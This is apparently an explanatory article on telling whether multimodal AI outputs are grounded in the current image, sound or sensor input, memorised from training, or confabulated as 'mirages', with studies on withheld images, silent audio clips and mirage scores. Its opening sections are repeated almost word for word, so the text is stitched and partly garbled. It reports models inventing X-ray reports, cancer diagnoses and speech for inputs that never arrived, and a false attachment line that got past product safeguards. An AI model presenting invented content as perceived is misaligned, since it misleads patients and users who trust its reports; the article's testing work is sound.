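# How to Tell Whether a Multimodal AI System Is Perceiving, Remembering or Making It Up

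## What it means for an answer to come from the present input

A multimodal AI system takes in text together with images, sound, video or robot sensor readings, and produces text or movements. People use these systems to read scans, describe photographs, copy figures from invoices and steer robot arms, and they assume the output is based on the data from the camera or file. That assumption can be wrong without any visible sign, because the many associations a system learned in training are often enough to produce a fluent, sometimes correct answer without using that data.

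If a chest X-ray fails to upload, the assistant receives the user's typed request for a reading but no image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in *Mirage* by sending GPT-5, an OpenAI model, a text-only request to interpret "this chest X-ray". The model returned a report in the usual radiological format, describing a heart of normal size and clear lungs with no fluid around them, and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. A doctor who saw only the report could not distinguish it from a report on a real X-ray.

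### Correctness and grounding

That report might be true, since many people who have a chest X-ray have clear lungs. An answer is grounded if it depends on the input in the right way. This is separate from whether the answer is correct, and all four combinations occur.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The film arrives and shows fluid at the base of the left lung. The assistant reports the fluid. | The film arrives. The assistant takes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung. |
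| Not grounded | The film never arrives. The assistant reports clear lungs, and the patient's lungs are clear. | The film never arrives. The assistant reports clear lungs, and the patient has pneumonia. |

Misreading a skin fold is an ordinary error that a sharper image or better training may fix. The report that was right about clear lungs only by luck is more troublesome, because an accuracy check won't catch it.

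*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) shows how little a benchmark score reveals about whether a model's answers come from the image. It compares versions of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 100 questions from VQA-RAD, a benchmark about radiology images. A version with extra training on medical text alone and another with extra training on medical images both scored 63%. With a plain grey rectangle in place of every image, the text-trained version still scored 51% and the image-trained version 44%. The seven-point gap could easily be chance on 100 questions. But many VQA-RAD questions have yes-or-no answers, which random guessing gets right half the time, so a model can earn a good part of a 63% score without the image.

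Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training, which lowers a loss that penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. They prove that the best possible model that ignores the image and the best possible model that uses it differ in average loss by exactly the conditional mutual information *I(A; V | Q)*, which measures how much information the image *V* adds about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known. If almost every training question about the colour of a banana has the answer "yellow", this quantity is close to zero, and using the image barely lowers the loss. Because the proof concerns ideal models, it shows that training permits answers that ignore the image but doesn't establish that any given model produces them.

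### Grounded, memorised and confabulated outputs

A grounded output depends, in the right way, on the system's current sensor data or input files. A memorised output, such as "yellow" for any banana, comes from associations stored in training, whether or not it fits the present scene. A confabulated output is content that the system invents and presents as if it had perceived it. When Asadi and colleagues asked Google's Gemini-3-Pro for a number plate without attaching an image, it gave a Texas plate, BYR 3342. Memorised and confabulated outputs both draw on the prior, which is what the system expects from its training and the wording of the question before it takes any image or sound into account.

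The line between memory and invention is blurry. When Asadi and colleagues asked models to identify the tissue on a microscope slide but attached no image, GPT-5 described kidney and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. They take such disagreements as confirmation that the models generate the content rather than recall it. I would not rely on that inference, because two models with different training could each recall a different typical slide.

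## What it means for an answer to come from the present input

A multimodal AI system takes in text along with images, sound, video or robot sensor readings, and produces text or movements. People use such systems to read scans, describe photographs, copy figures from invoices and steer robot arms, and they assume that the output is based on what the camera or file delivered. That assumption can be wrong without any visible sign, because the associations a system learned in training are often enough to produce a fluent, sometimes correct, answer without using the image, recording or sensor reading.

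If a chest X-ray fails to upload, the assistant receives the user's request for a reading but no picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in *Mirage* by sending GPT-5, an OpenAI model, a text-only request to interpret "this chest X-ray". The model returned a report in the usual radiological format, describing a heart of normal size and clear lungs with no fluid around them, and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. A doctor who had only the report could not tell it from a report on a real X-ray.

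### Correctness and grounding

That report might be true, since many people who have a chest X-ray have clear lungs. An answer is grounded if it depends on the input in the right way, which is separate from whether it is correct. Some answers are both grounded and correct, some are only one of these, and some are neither.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The film arrives and shows fluid at the base of the left lung. The assistant reports the fluid. | The film arrives. The assistant takes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung. |
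| Not grounded | The film never arrives. The assistant reports clear lungs, and the patient's lungs are clear. | The film never arrives. The assistant reports clear lungs, and the patient has pneumonia. |

Misreading a skin fold is an ordinary error that a sharper image or better training may fix. The report that was right about clear lungs only by luck is a bigger problem, because it passes an accuracy check.

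*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) shows that a model's score reveals little about whether its answers come from the image. The paper compared versions of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 100 questions from VQA-RAD, a benchmark about radiology images. A version with extra training on medical text alone and a version with extra training on medical images both scored 63%. When every image was replaced with a plain grey rectangle, the text-trained version still scored 51% and the image-trained version 44%. With only 100 questions, that seven-point gap could easily be chance. Some of the correct answers without images may also be lucky guesses, since many VQA-RAD questions are yes-or-no and a random guess gets those right half the time. But lucky guesses count towards the 63% too, and the score doesn't separate them from answers based on the image.

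Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. Training lowers a loss, which is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. They prove that the best possible models with and without access to the image differ in average loss by exactly *I(A; V | Q)*, the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image *V* tells us about the answer *A* once we know the question *Q*. If almost every training question about the colour of a banana has the answer "yellow", this quantity is close to zero, and using the image barely lowers the loss. Because the proof concerns ideal models, it shows that training permits answers that ignore the image, but not that any given model produces them.

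### Grounded, memorised and confabulated outputs

A grounded output depends, in the right way, on what the system's sensors or input files currently provide. A memorised output comes from associations stored in training, whether or not it fits the present scene, as when a system answers "yellow" for any banana. A confabulated output is invented content that the system presents as if it had perceived it. For example, when Asadi and colleagues asked Google's Gemini-3-Pro for a number plate without attaching an image, it gave a Texas plate, BYR 3342. Memorised and confabulated outputs both draw on the prior, which is what the system expects from training and the wording of the question before it takes any image or sound into account.

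Memory and invention are not sharply distinct. When two models were asked to name the tissue on a microscope slide, with no image attached, GPT-5 described kidney and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues take such disagreements as confirmation that the models generate the content rather than recall it. The inference is weak, because two models with different training could each recall a different typical slide. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar division inside the models, between answers that come straight from textual biases and answers that rest on a "spurious image", false visual content in the model's internal representation. They offer this as a hypothesis and leave the causal test to later work. It is usually easier to show that an output is ungrounded than to show which kind of ungrounded output it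 is.

The X-ray report is also a mirage, a confident description of an input that was never there. Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to a real input, such as a kettle to a photograph of a kitchen that has none. Anyone can find that error by looking at the photograph, but a mirage has no input to check it against. A mirage can also be true, as the report of clear lungs may be. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested produced mirages for more than 60% of questions on average. Ahmed and colleagues also use the word for answers about blank or unrelated images, reasoning that the picture the question asks about is missing in those cases too.

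Philosophers also use "grounded" to mean that a system's symbols refer to things in the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that typical image-and-text models lack this kind of grounding. A model that lacks it could still give answers that follow the X-ray closely, and this section is only about whether answers do that.

### A criterion in four parts

Philosophers of perception have partly explained what "in the right way" means. In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, Lewis (1980) imagined a blind person with a light meter on the head. When the scene is bright enough, the meter switches on electrodes that produce the experience of one particular landscape, and by chance that landscape lies ahead. The scene causes the experience and matches it, but the person does not see the scene, because a different landscape of equal brightness would have produced the same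 experience. Lewis concluded that sight requires a suitable pattern of counterfactual dependence, in which different scenes would have caused different, matching experiences. An assistant that registers only that some X-ray is present, and then issues the standard normal report, is like the person with the light meter, because a different X-ray would have produced the same report.

For an AI system the criterion comes to this:

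1. The output changes when the relevant feature of the scene changes.
2. The output stays the same when irrelevant features change.
3. The influence runs through the sensor and not through accompanying text.
4. The input is the current one.

Ahmed and colleagues express the first condition as a number. They compare the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers when it has this image with the probabilities it gives when it has another image and the same question:

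$$G = \mathbb{E}_{Q,V,V'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q,V)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid Q,V')\big)\big]$$

Here *V′* is a second image, drawn independently from those that go with question *Q*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over answers of *p* log(*p*/*p′*), where *p* and *p′* are an answer's probabilities given the first and second image. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model gives "yes, there is fluid" a probability of 0.9 for one film and 0.2 for another. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. *G* is the average divergence over many questions and pairs of images. If *G* = 0, the images have no effect on the model's answer probabilities.

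Another real image makes a better comparison than a blank one. A black rectangle removes the evidence, but it is also an unusual input, which may itself change the output. *GeoPID* (2026) reports how much information about the answer one part of a model's internal representation holds. For InternVL3-8B, the figure was 0.415 with the right image, 0.032 with another image from the same question category and 0.027 with one from a different category. The figure fell almost as far with an image from the same category as with one from a different category, so the information must have come from the particular picture and not from its general type.

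An image swap is a useful test only if it changes the feature that determines the correct answer. Two X-rays of healthy lungs, for example, should get the same answer. Zafar and colleagues swapped images at random and counted every unchanged answer as a failure to use the image. This overstates how often such failures happen, especially on yes-or-no questions.

The condition on irrelevant features guards against a model that reacts to any disturbance. *Evidence-RL* (2026) separates dependence on the image in general from dependence on the evidence for the answer. The method neutralises the region that should hold the evidence and measures how far the log-probability of the given answer falls. Because covering any part of a picture may disturb the output, it repeats the test on other regions of equal area and counts only a fall clearly larger than the falls elsewhere. *R$^{3}$Sieve* (2026)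 applies the same idea to signals at several stages of a model's processing, comparing each signal with its value on an input that lacks the relevant condition or differs only in something the signal should ignore.

*Censored Vision* discusses a hard case for this criterion, which Lewis himself supplied. Someone's eyes work perfectly, but a censor stands by to ensure that they would have the same experience whatever the scene. The scene causes the experience in the normal way, yet the experience doesn't depend on the scene. A strong prior can have the same effect in a model, which may detect the yellow of a banana in a photograph but would also answer "yellow" if the banana were blue. By the criterion, "yellow" is ungrounded even for the yellow banana, because the answer carries no information about the colour in the photograph. Someone who wants to know what happened inside the model on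 that occasion can fairly object, and would have to examine its internal computation.

Text that accompanies an image can make a system seem to be using the image when it isn't. If software passes on file names such as "pneumonia_017", swapping files changes the name along with the picture, so the output may follow every swap even if the system ignores the picture. Captions and patient histories create the same problem, so a tester has to keep the text fixed while changing the image. Text can even lead a system to answer as if it had an image when there is none. Asadi and colleagues found that adding a line stating the number of attachments sharply raised the rate of these mirages, although they had attached nothing.

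The requirement that the input be current rules out cases like the mirror example in PhilPapers' *The Causal Theory of Perception*. A person seems to see a red ball at a certain spot, and a red ball is there, but a mirror hides it and reflects a duplicate. Similarly, a model might be given a film from the wrong patient that happens to show the same finding. Its report is true and faithful to the pixels, but it is not a reading of this patient's chest. A screenshot from before the last click, or a frozen camera frame on a robot, causes the same failure. In these cases the model may have done nothing wrong, and the fault lies in the software that supplied the input.

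### How an image becomes an answer or a movement

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. A learned projection then converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. In the models that Ben-Levi and colleagues studied, the image tokens come before the words of the question, and the language model processes them all as one sequence. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision instead keeps the image out of the sequence and gives the language model access to it through separate connections.

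The language model is a stack of layers. At each position in the sequence, a vector called the residual stream passes from layer to layer. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier positions to the stream, then a small network transforms the result and adds its own output. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every possible next token. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

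If the image is missing, the model processes a shorter sequence and computes logits in the same way, so it can report on an absent X-ray without malfunctioning. When the image is present, its contribution and that of the prior are added together in the same stream, and the finished sentence doesn't show which source it came from. But a tester can intervene on the image tokens. *Evidence-RL* neutralises a region by replacing its tokens with the average of their neighbours and leaving the rest unchanged.

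A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually has a similar front end, but it takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. Some designs cut movements into small steps and treat each step as a token, while others add a network that outputs continuous motion. The model runs in a loop, so each movement changes the next camera image. Many robots also feed the model their joint positions, so it can complete a practised motion with little use of the camera.

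### Four levels of claim

The claim "This assistant reads X-rays" may be about a whole system, a benchmark, one question or one answer, and evidence that it is true at one of these levels seldom settles whether it is true at another.

A whole system includes the upload software, the standing instructions and any safeguards around the model, so testing the model alone doesn't show how the product will behave. Asadi and colleagues found fewer mirages in the companies' consumer interfaces than through direct programming access to the models, until they added the line about attachments.

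Different averages from the same benchmark can support opposite conclusions. On VQA-RAD, random image swaps changed 43% of the original Qwen model's answers and only 29% of the image-trained version's. Yet accuracy fell by 9 points for the original and 17 for the image-trained version. Zafar and colleagues conclude from the lower rate of change that training weakened the use of images, but this is doubtful. The questions were worded the same in both runs, so the 17-point drop can only have come from the images. The trained model changed fewer answers, but those changes reduced its accuracy more. With 100 questions, neither interpretation is secure.

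A tester can find out whether a model needs the picture to answer a particular question by keeping the wording the same and changing the picture. Ahmed and colleagues asked a model each question with its own image, a black image, another image from the same domain and an image from a different domain. An average score over a thousand questions doesn't show which of them the model needs the picture to answer.

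A single answer is the hardest case to judge. Ben-Levi and colleagues note that nobody can identify a mirage from the output alone when an image is present. As a proxy, they label a response mirage-like if the model gives the same answer, in similar words, without the image. Ahmed and colleagues define a finer measure for one answer *a*, the evidence advantage log *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, ∅), where ∅ stands for a blank input. If the answer has a probability of 0.90 with the film and 0.85 without it, the advantage is only about 0.06. An advantage this small does not prove that the model ignored the film, since the film and the prior may both have supported the same answer.

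## Withholding the image and seeing whether the system notices

The easiest way to test whether a system's answers come from an image is to leave the image out. The tester asks a question that makes sense only with a picture, attaches nothing, and checks whether the reply mentions that the image is missing. The test takes a few minutes, needs no access to the model's internals, and reproduces what happens when a user's upload fails.

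### Running the test

The tester has to ask a question that presupposes an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without saying whether one is attached. A question about the phase of the moon is ambiguous because it could be about tonight's sky, so Asadi and colleagues added "Answer based on the image." to questions like this. The tester starts a new conversation for each question so that no earlier picture is available. The tester also doesn't mention that the image is missing, because telling the system this and asking for a best guess would no longer test whether it notices.

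A system that has been given no X-ray can reply in three ways. It may say that no X-ray came through and ask for it. It may describe a finding anyway, such as a fracture of the sixth rib on the left. Or it may give a hedged reply, which falls between the two: "This is probably a rib fracture, though the image quality makes it hard to be sure." That reply expresses doubt about the fracture but not about whether the system received an X-ray, so a reader would still believe that it had one. Hedged replies are therefore worth counting separately, with a note of what each one expresses doubt about.

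Replies vary from run to run, so a few questions provide only weak evidence. If a system notices the missing image in all of 20 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. With 200 trials and no failures, the limit falls to about 1.5%. The tester should also run the same questions with their images attached, because a system that always claims to have received no image would otherwise get a perfect result.

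### Omitted, blank and noisy images

Instead of omitting the image, a tester can send a blank one or random noise, but each of these tests has a different correct answer.

| What the tester sends | What reaches the model | Correct reply | Fault it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | Text only, with no image tokens | No image arrived | A failed upload |
| A black or grey rectangle | Image tokens for a uniform picture | The picture is blank | A covered lens |
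| Random noise | Image tokens for a meaningless texture | The picture shows only noise | A corrupted file |

Leaving out the image removes both its content and every sign that an image is present. A system can therefore pass the test without examining any image, because the software can count attachments and the model's input contains no image tokens. The tester also can't tell whether a difference between answers given with and without the image comes from the image's content or merely from the presence of image tokens.

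A blank rectangle keeps the image tokens but removes the content. It is still a picture, though, so "The image is completely black" is a grounded answer, and a scorer who looks only for "no image was provided" would wrongly mark it as a failure. A black rectangle can also look like evidence in an X-ray test, because air appears dark on an X-ray. A system that replies "clear lungs" may have ignored the rectangle or badly misread it, so grey is a little safer here.

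A model's response to noise is harder to interpret than its response to the other inputs. The vision encoder has probably had little or no training on noise, and its vectors for it may resemble those for gravel, carpet or a grainy ultrasound scan. A model that then describes gravel may have misread its input, which is an ordinary error rather than a mirage. Noise is more useful for testing how a product handles damaged files.

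A sensible order is to omit the image first, then repeat the same questions with a blank one. A system that passes the first test but describes a fracture in a grey rectangle can detect when no image is attached, but not when the image contains nothing to support an answer.

### The Phantom-0 experiment

The mirage rate of more than 60% in the previous section comes from Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions that Asadi and colleagues wrote for this test. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, retinal photographs, birds, paintings, circuit diagrams and handwriting. The researchers sent each question as plain text, with no further instructions, to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in versions with and without extended reasoning.

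Many of the invented details were very precise. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini-3-Pro gave a count of exactly ninety-eight. When asked to name a celestial object, it described Mars with a white polar cap, while GPT-4.1 described Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon.

Asadi and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether each reply mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty, and they counted every reply that did neither as a mirage. This rule can err in both directions. It misses the hedged reply about the rib fracture, although that reply describes a film that does not exist. It would also count a confident general remark that ribs are the bones most often broken in the chest, although that remark describes no image. The rate is best read as the share of replies that give the user no warning, which is arguably what matters most to the user.

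The result also depends heavily on the wording around the question. In a second run, Asadi and colleagues added an instruction of a kind common in evaluations, which told the model that it was a vision-language assistant and should base its statements "on the visual evidence in the data". The mirage rate rose for every model except one of the extended-reasoning models, and for most models it reached 90 to 100%. Evaluators use such instructions to make models rely more on the image, but the wording also implies that there is an image, and the models answered as if there were one. Commercial products often have similar standing instructions, so a tester should run the questions with the product's own instructions in place.

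Phantom-0 is too small to measure small differences reliably. Across 200 questions, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points. In a category of ten questions, six mirages could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so the results can't show that a model is worse on paintings than on X-rays. The overall finding does not depend on such differences.

### Diagnoses from missing medical images

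In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues looked at what the invented medical images contained. They asked Gemini-3-Pro for a description and final diagnosis of five kinds of image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which words the system samples.

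"Normal" was among the most frequent results, as were replies with no diagnosis, including refusals and replies in which the system noticed that the image was missing. But diagnoses of disease, taken together, clearly outnumbered these. Some of the most common were conditions that demand immediate action, including melanoma, carcinoma and ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a type of heart attack. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

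Two features of the request limit what we can conclude from this result. It began by falsely stating that one image was attached, which Asadi and colleagues included to imitate the information that software passes along with real images. It also asked for a "final diagnosis", which encourages the model to name a disease. The experiment therefore measures what the model invents when the wording pushes it to invent, not how often a failed upload leads to a false alarm. The skew may also not hold for other models or wordings. GPT-5's report on the absent chest X-ray described a healthy patient, and that error carries the opposite danger because it may stop someone from seeking treatment.

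Asadi and colleagues call the diagnoses biased towards pathology, which is true relative to the general population. But the medical images that people publish and discuss probably show disease far more often than images from a random sample of patients would, and a model that substitutes a typical training example for the missing image would reproduce that imbalance. If this explanation is right, the skew comes from the model's prior and should differ between specialities according to what people publish.

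### Developers' own tests

Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and tested its models on the questions alone. According to *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

Training probably caused the drop. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company removed important content from some training requests, including images that the user was asking about, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The 9% is encouraging, but the test closely resembles the training, so the result does not show that GPT-5 would notice a missing X-ray as reliably as a missing chart.

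The 9% is also far below the 60% in Phantom-0, where GPT-5 was among the models tested. But OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5 with reasoning on questions about charts, while the 60% is an average over several companies' models, some running with little or no reasoning, on 20 kinds of question. A rate from one set of questions may not apply to another.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) described a setback with GPT-5.2 Thinking, which at first seemed more willing than earlier models to invent answers when images were missing. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer". A model can't follow that instruction and also mention that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow it. The results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 also may not be comparable, because OpenAI reported replies it classed as deceptive for GPT-5 but measured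 whether the model attempted an answer for GPT-5.2.

The integer problem also arises outside this benchmark. Software that extracts totals from invoices often accepts only a bare number, so the system has no way to report a missing page. A tester should try each question with and without the format restriction. If the system reports the missing image only when it can write a sentence, allowing a reply that means "no image" may fix the problem.

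Overall honesty figures can hide this kind of failure. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real conversations, slightly less often than GPT-5, despite its trouble with missing images. Few conversations involve a lost attachment, so such failures barely affect the average. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) again estimates deception in realistic use, by having the new model write fresh final replies to past conversations. This helps predict how often users will meet a problem, but it doesn't give the failure rate when an image is missing. On health questions, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 and was weaker when information might be missing. This is a related weakness, although those questions did not test for absent images.

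Anthropic uses the term "input hallucinations" for cases where a model misrepresents what it has received. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a set of 500 prompts that lack some context, such as an attachment. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview avoided inventing content on 93.8% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.8%. With 500 prompts, that two-point gap could easily be chance. The missing attachments may also include spreadsheets or contracts, so these are not mirage rates for images.

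By the developers' figures, several models from 2025 and 2026 failed roughly 6 to 9% of the time on tests that the developers designed themselves. Both companies have since released newer models. Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model can have a higher mirage rate than its predecessors. An upgrade may therefore not solve the problem, and the test is worth repeating after each update for anyone who relies on a particular product.

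### Speech in silent recordings

The same test works for sound. For *MECAT*, a benchmark for audio understanding, Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models two clips with no discernible speech and asked them to describe the speech content in a caption. This is like sending a blank image, because the model does receive a recording and the correct reply is that nobody speaks in it.

Twelve of the 17 models reported speech in at least one clip, and seven did so in both. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B supplied the words "I'm gonna be a daddy". Gemini-3-Flash described a man counting in Spanish before a guitar begins to play. Five models reported no speech in either clip, but two of them named other sounds, such as a drum set or a closing door. Only Qwen3-Omni-Flash-1201, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro stated that neither clip contained speech.

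Two clips are too few to estimate a rate or rank the models, but they show that a model can be good at describing real sound and still invent things. Gemini-3-Pro had the highest overall captioning score of the 17 models, yet it described one clip as a "dramatic monologue" in an urgent, hushed voice. The older Gemini-2.5 models made no such mistake on either clip.

The clips may not have been completely silent, because Niu and colleagues sorted their recordings with an automatic sound classifier, and one model described the second clip as a single low electronic tone. If there was a faint hum, a model that reported a machine may have detected a real sound. But a hum does not explain a sentence about becoming a father. Two different models also produced "thank you" for the same clip, which looks more like a memorised output than an invention, perhaps because many of the recordings used in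 training end with those words.

### What a pass and a failure establish

Noticing that an image is missing is useful, but even a very crude system can do it. A few lines of software that count attachments and ask for an upload when the count is zero would pass every trial without opening a picture. Some commercial safeguards may not be much more sophisticated, since Asadi and colleagues got past them with the false line about attachments.

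A pass therefore does not show whether the system uses an image it has received. It may ask for a missing photograph and then, after receiving it, answer from the prior alone. Training a model to decline when an image is missing can improve its result on this test without making it use images more.

A failure shows just as little about how a system handles images that are present. Asadi and colleagues state explicitly that they do not claim models never use images, and an assistant that invents a report after a failed upload may still read real films carefully. But a failure does remove one common reason for trust. If a system can write a detailed, confident description without a picture, detail and confidence are no evidence that it used the picture on other occasions.

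The two faults also need different remedies. A hospital can install software that blocks any request without an attachment, which stops the assistant from reporting on films it never received. That software doesn't help when the assistant receives a film and ignores it.

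## Measuring how much of a test score survives without the input

A model that overlooks a missing X-ray may still read the X-rays it does receive. A tester can measure how much its results depend on images by running a whole benchmark with and without them and comparing the accuracies. Asadi and colleagues define a model's mirage score as its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them.

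MicroVQA, for example, contains 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is 43.8/61.5, or 0.71.

Despite its name, the score is based on correct answers rather than on mirages, which the mirage rate from Phantom-0 counts. Asadi and colleagues told the models to select exactly one option, so a correct letter counts even if the model describes no image.

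A low score is also ambiguous. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open systems yes-or-no questions. Without the X-rays, Google's Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present. Its mirage score on those questions would be zero regardless of how well it reads X-rays.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

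MicroVQA questions have five options, so random guessing gets 20% of them right. Lucky guesses raise both accuracies, but they make up a larger part of the lower one, and this pushes the mirage score up. The usual correction assumes that a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among *m* options, which gives an accuracy of *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. Solving for *k* in each run and dividing gives

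$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{A_{\text{without}} - 1/m}{A_{\text{with}} - 1/m} = \frac{0.438 - 0.2}{0.615 - 0.2} \approx 0.57$$

Without images, the model keeps 0.71 of its published accuracy and 0.57 of its advantage over guessing. The practical benefit of the images is the difference between the runs, which is 185 more correct answers, or about 18 points, and neither ratio measures it.

The correction matters most when guessing is easy. If a model scores 60% without images and 75% with them on yes-or-no questions, its mirage score is 0.80, but the corrected score is 0.40.

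Random guessing is also not always the right baseline. In one block of 452 questions that Lotfinia and colleagues used, the finding asked about was always present, so a system that always answered "yes" would score 100%. A language model that received only the question text scored 91.8% on this block, 4.5 percentage points more than Gemma-4-26B scored with the X-rays. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging a system's accuracy on "yes" questions with its accuracy on "no" questions, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Over all 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, the text-only model's balanced accuracy was 49.4%, while the systems that used the images reached 62.3% to 68.5%.

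### Comparing the two runs question by question

Because both runs use the same questions, a tester can compare results on each question as well as total scores. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for Japanese medical licensing exams, sorting questions by whether the model got them right only with the image, only without it, both times or neither time.

Asadi and colleagues' totals for GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA don't determine how many questions belong in each group. If the model got 350 questions right both times, the table would look like this:

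| | Right without the image | Wrong without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the image | 350 | 291 |
| Wrong with the image | 106 | 295 |

The image would then have corrected 291 answers and spoiled 106. Some of those changes would be due to chance, because a model's answers vary between runs. The model may also have used the image for some of the 350, since the image and the wording may both have supported the same answer.

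The difference between the runs comes only from the questions whose result changed. With *b* = 291 corrected answers, *c* = 106 spoiled answers and *n* = 1,042 questions, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

This gives a gain of 17.8 points, with an interval from 14.2 to 21.3. The margin of about 3.6 points depends on the assumed overlap. It would be 2.3 points if all 456 answers that were right without images were also right with them, and 5.8 points if only 55 were, the smallest overlap the totals allow.

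A tester can calculate an interval for the mirage score itself with a few lines of code. The tester draws 1,042 questions at random with replacement, keeps each question's two results together, and recalculates the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. For the assumed table, the interval runs from roughly 0.66 to 0.76 for the mirage score and from roughly 0.50 to 0.65 for the corrected score. Questions about the same patient are not independent, so if the test includes several, the tester should draw patients instead of questions, as Lotfinia and colleagues did.

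Pairing also matters when comparing systems. The text-only model that Lotfinia and colleagues tested scored 55.3% over all their questions, 7.4 points more than the 47.9% scored by LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that receives the images. But the two systems left different questions unanswered. On the questions that both answered, the text-only model led by 4.6 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 6.3.

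The benefit of images can also vary greatly within one benchmark. Xun and colleagues found that images added an average of 5.7 points to the accuracy of commercial models on the physician exam and 39.8 points on the exam for public health nurses. The accuracies with images on the nurses' exam are all multiples of 1/36, so the 39.8-point gain probably comes from only 36 questions. A single model's gain on so few questions could have a margin of error of nearly 20 points.

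### Results across benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues calculated mirage scores for GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three covered general subjects (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). Averaged over the benchmarks, the models kept about 70 to 80% of their accuracy without images or video. Averaged over the models, the share of accuracy kept ranged from 60 to 99% depending on the benchmark, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

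Asadi and colleagues also report that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them, which is equivalent to a mirage score above 0.5. This means little on VQA-RAD, because they used only yes-or-no questions. Coin flips would score 50%, so images could add at most 50 points.

The claim also conflicts with the same paper's counts for three models on three benchmarks. The scores below come from those counts, corrected for five options on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and four on MMMU-Pro.

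| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
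| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Adding the images more than doubled Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Different prompts between runs might explain the conflict. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on those two benchmarks. They attribute the increase to patterns and leaked test questions in its training data. On these figures, Gemini-3-Pro was the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them.

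OpenAI's model also ran at different levels of reasoning effort, high with images and medium without them, because high effort sometimes led to endless output. Asadi and colleagues compared the two levels on some of the datasets and found no significant difference, so the mismatch probably had little effect.

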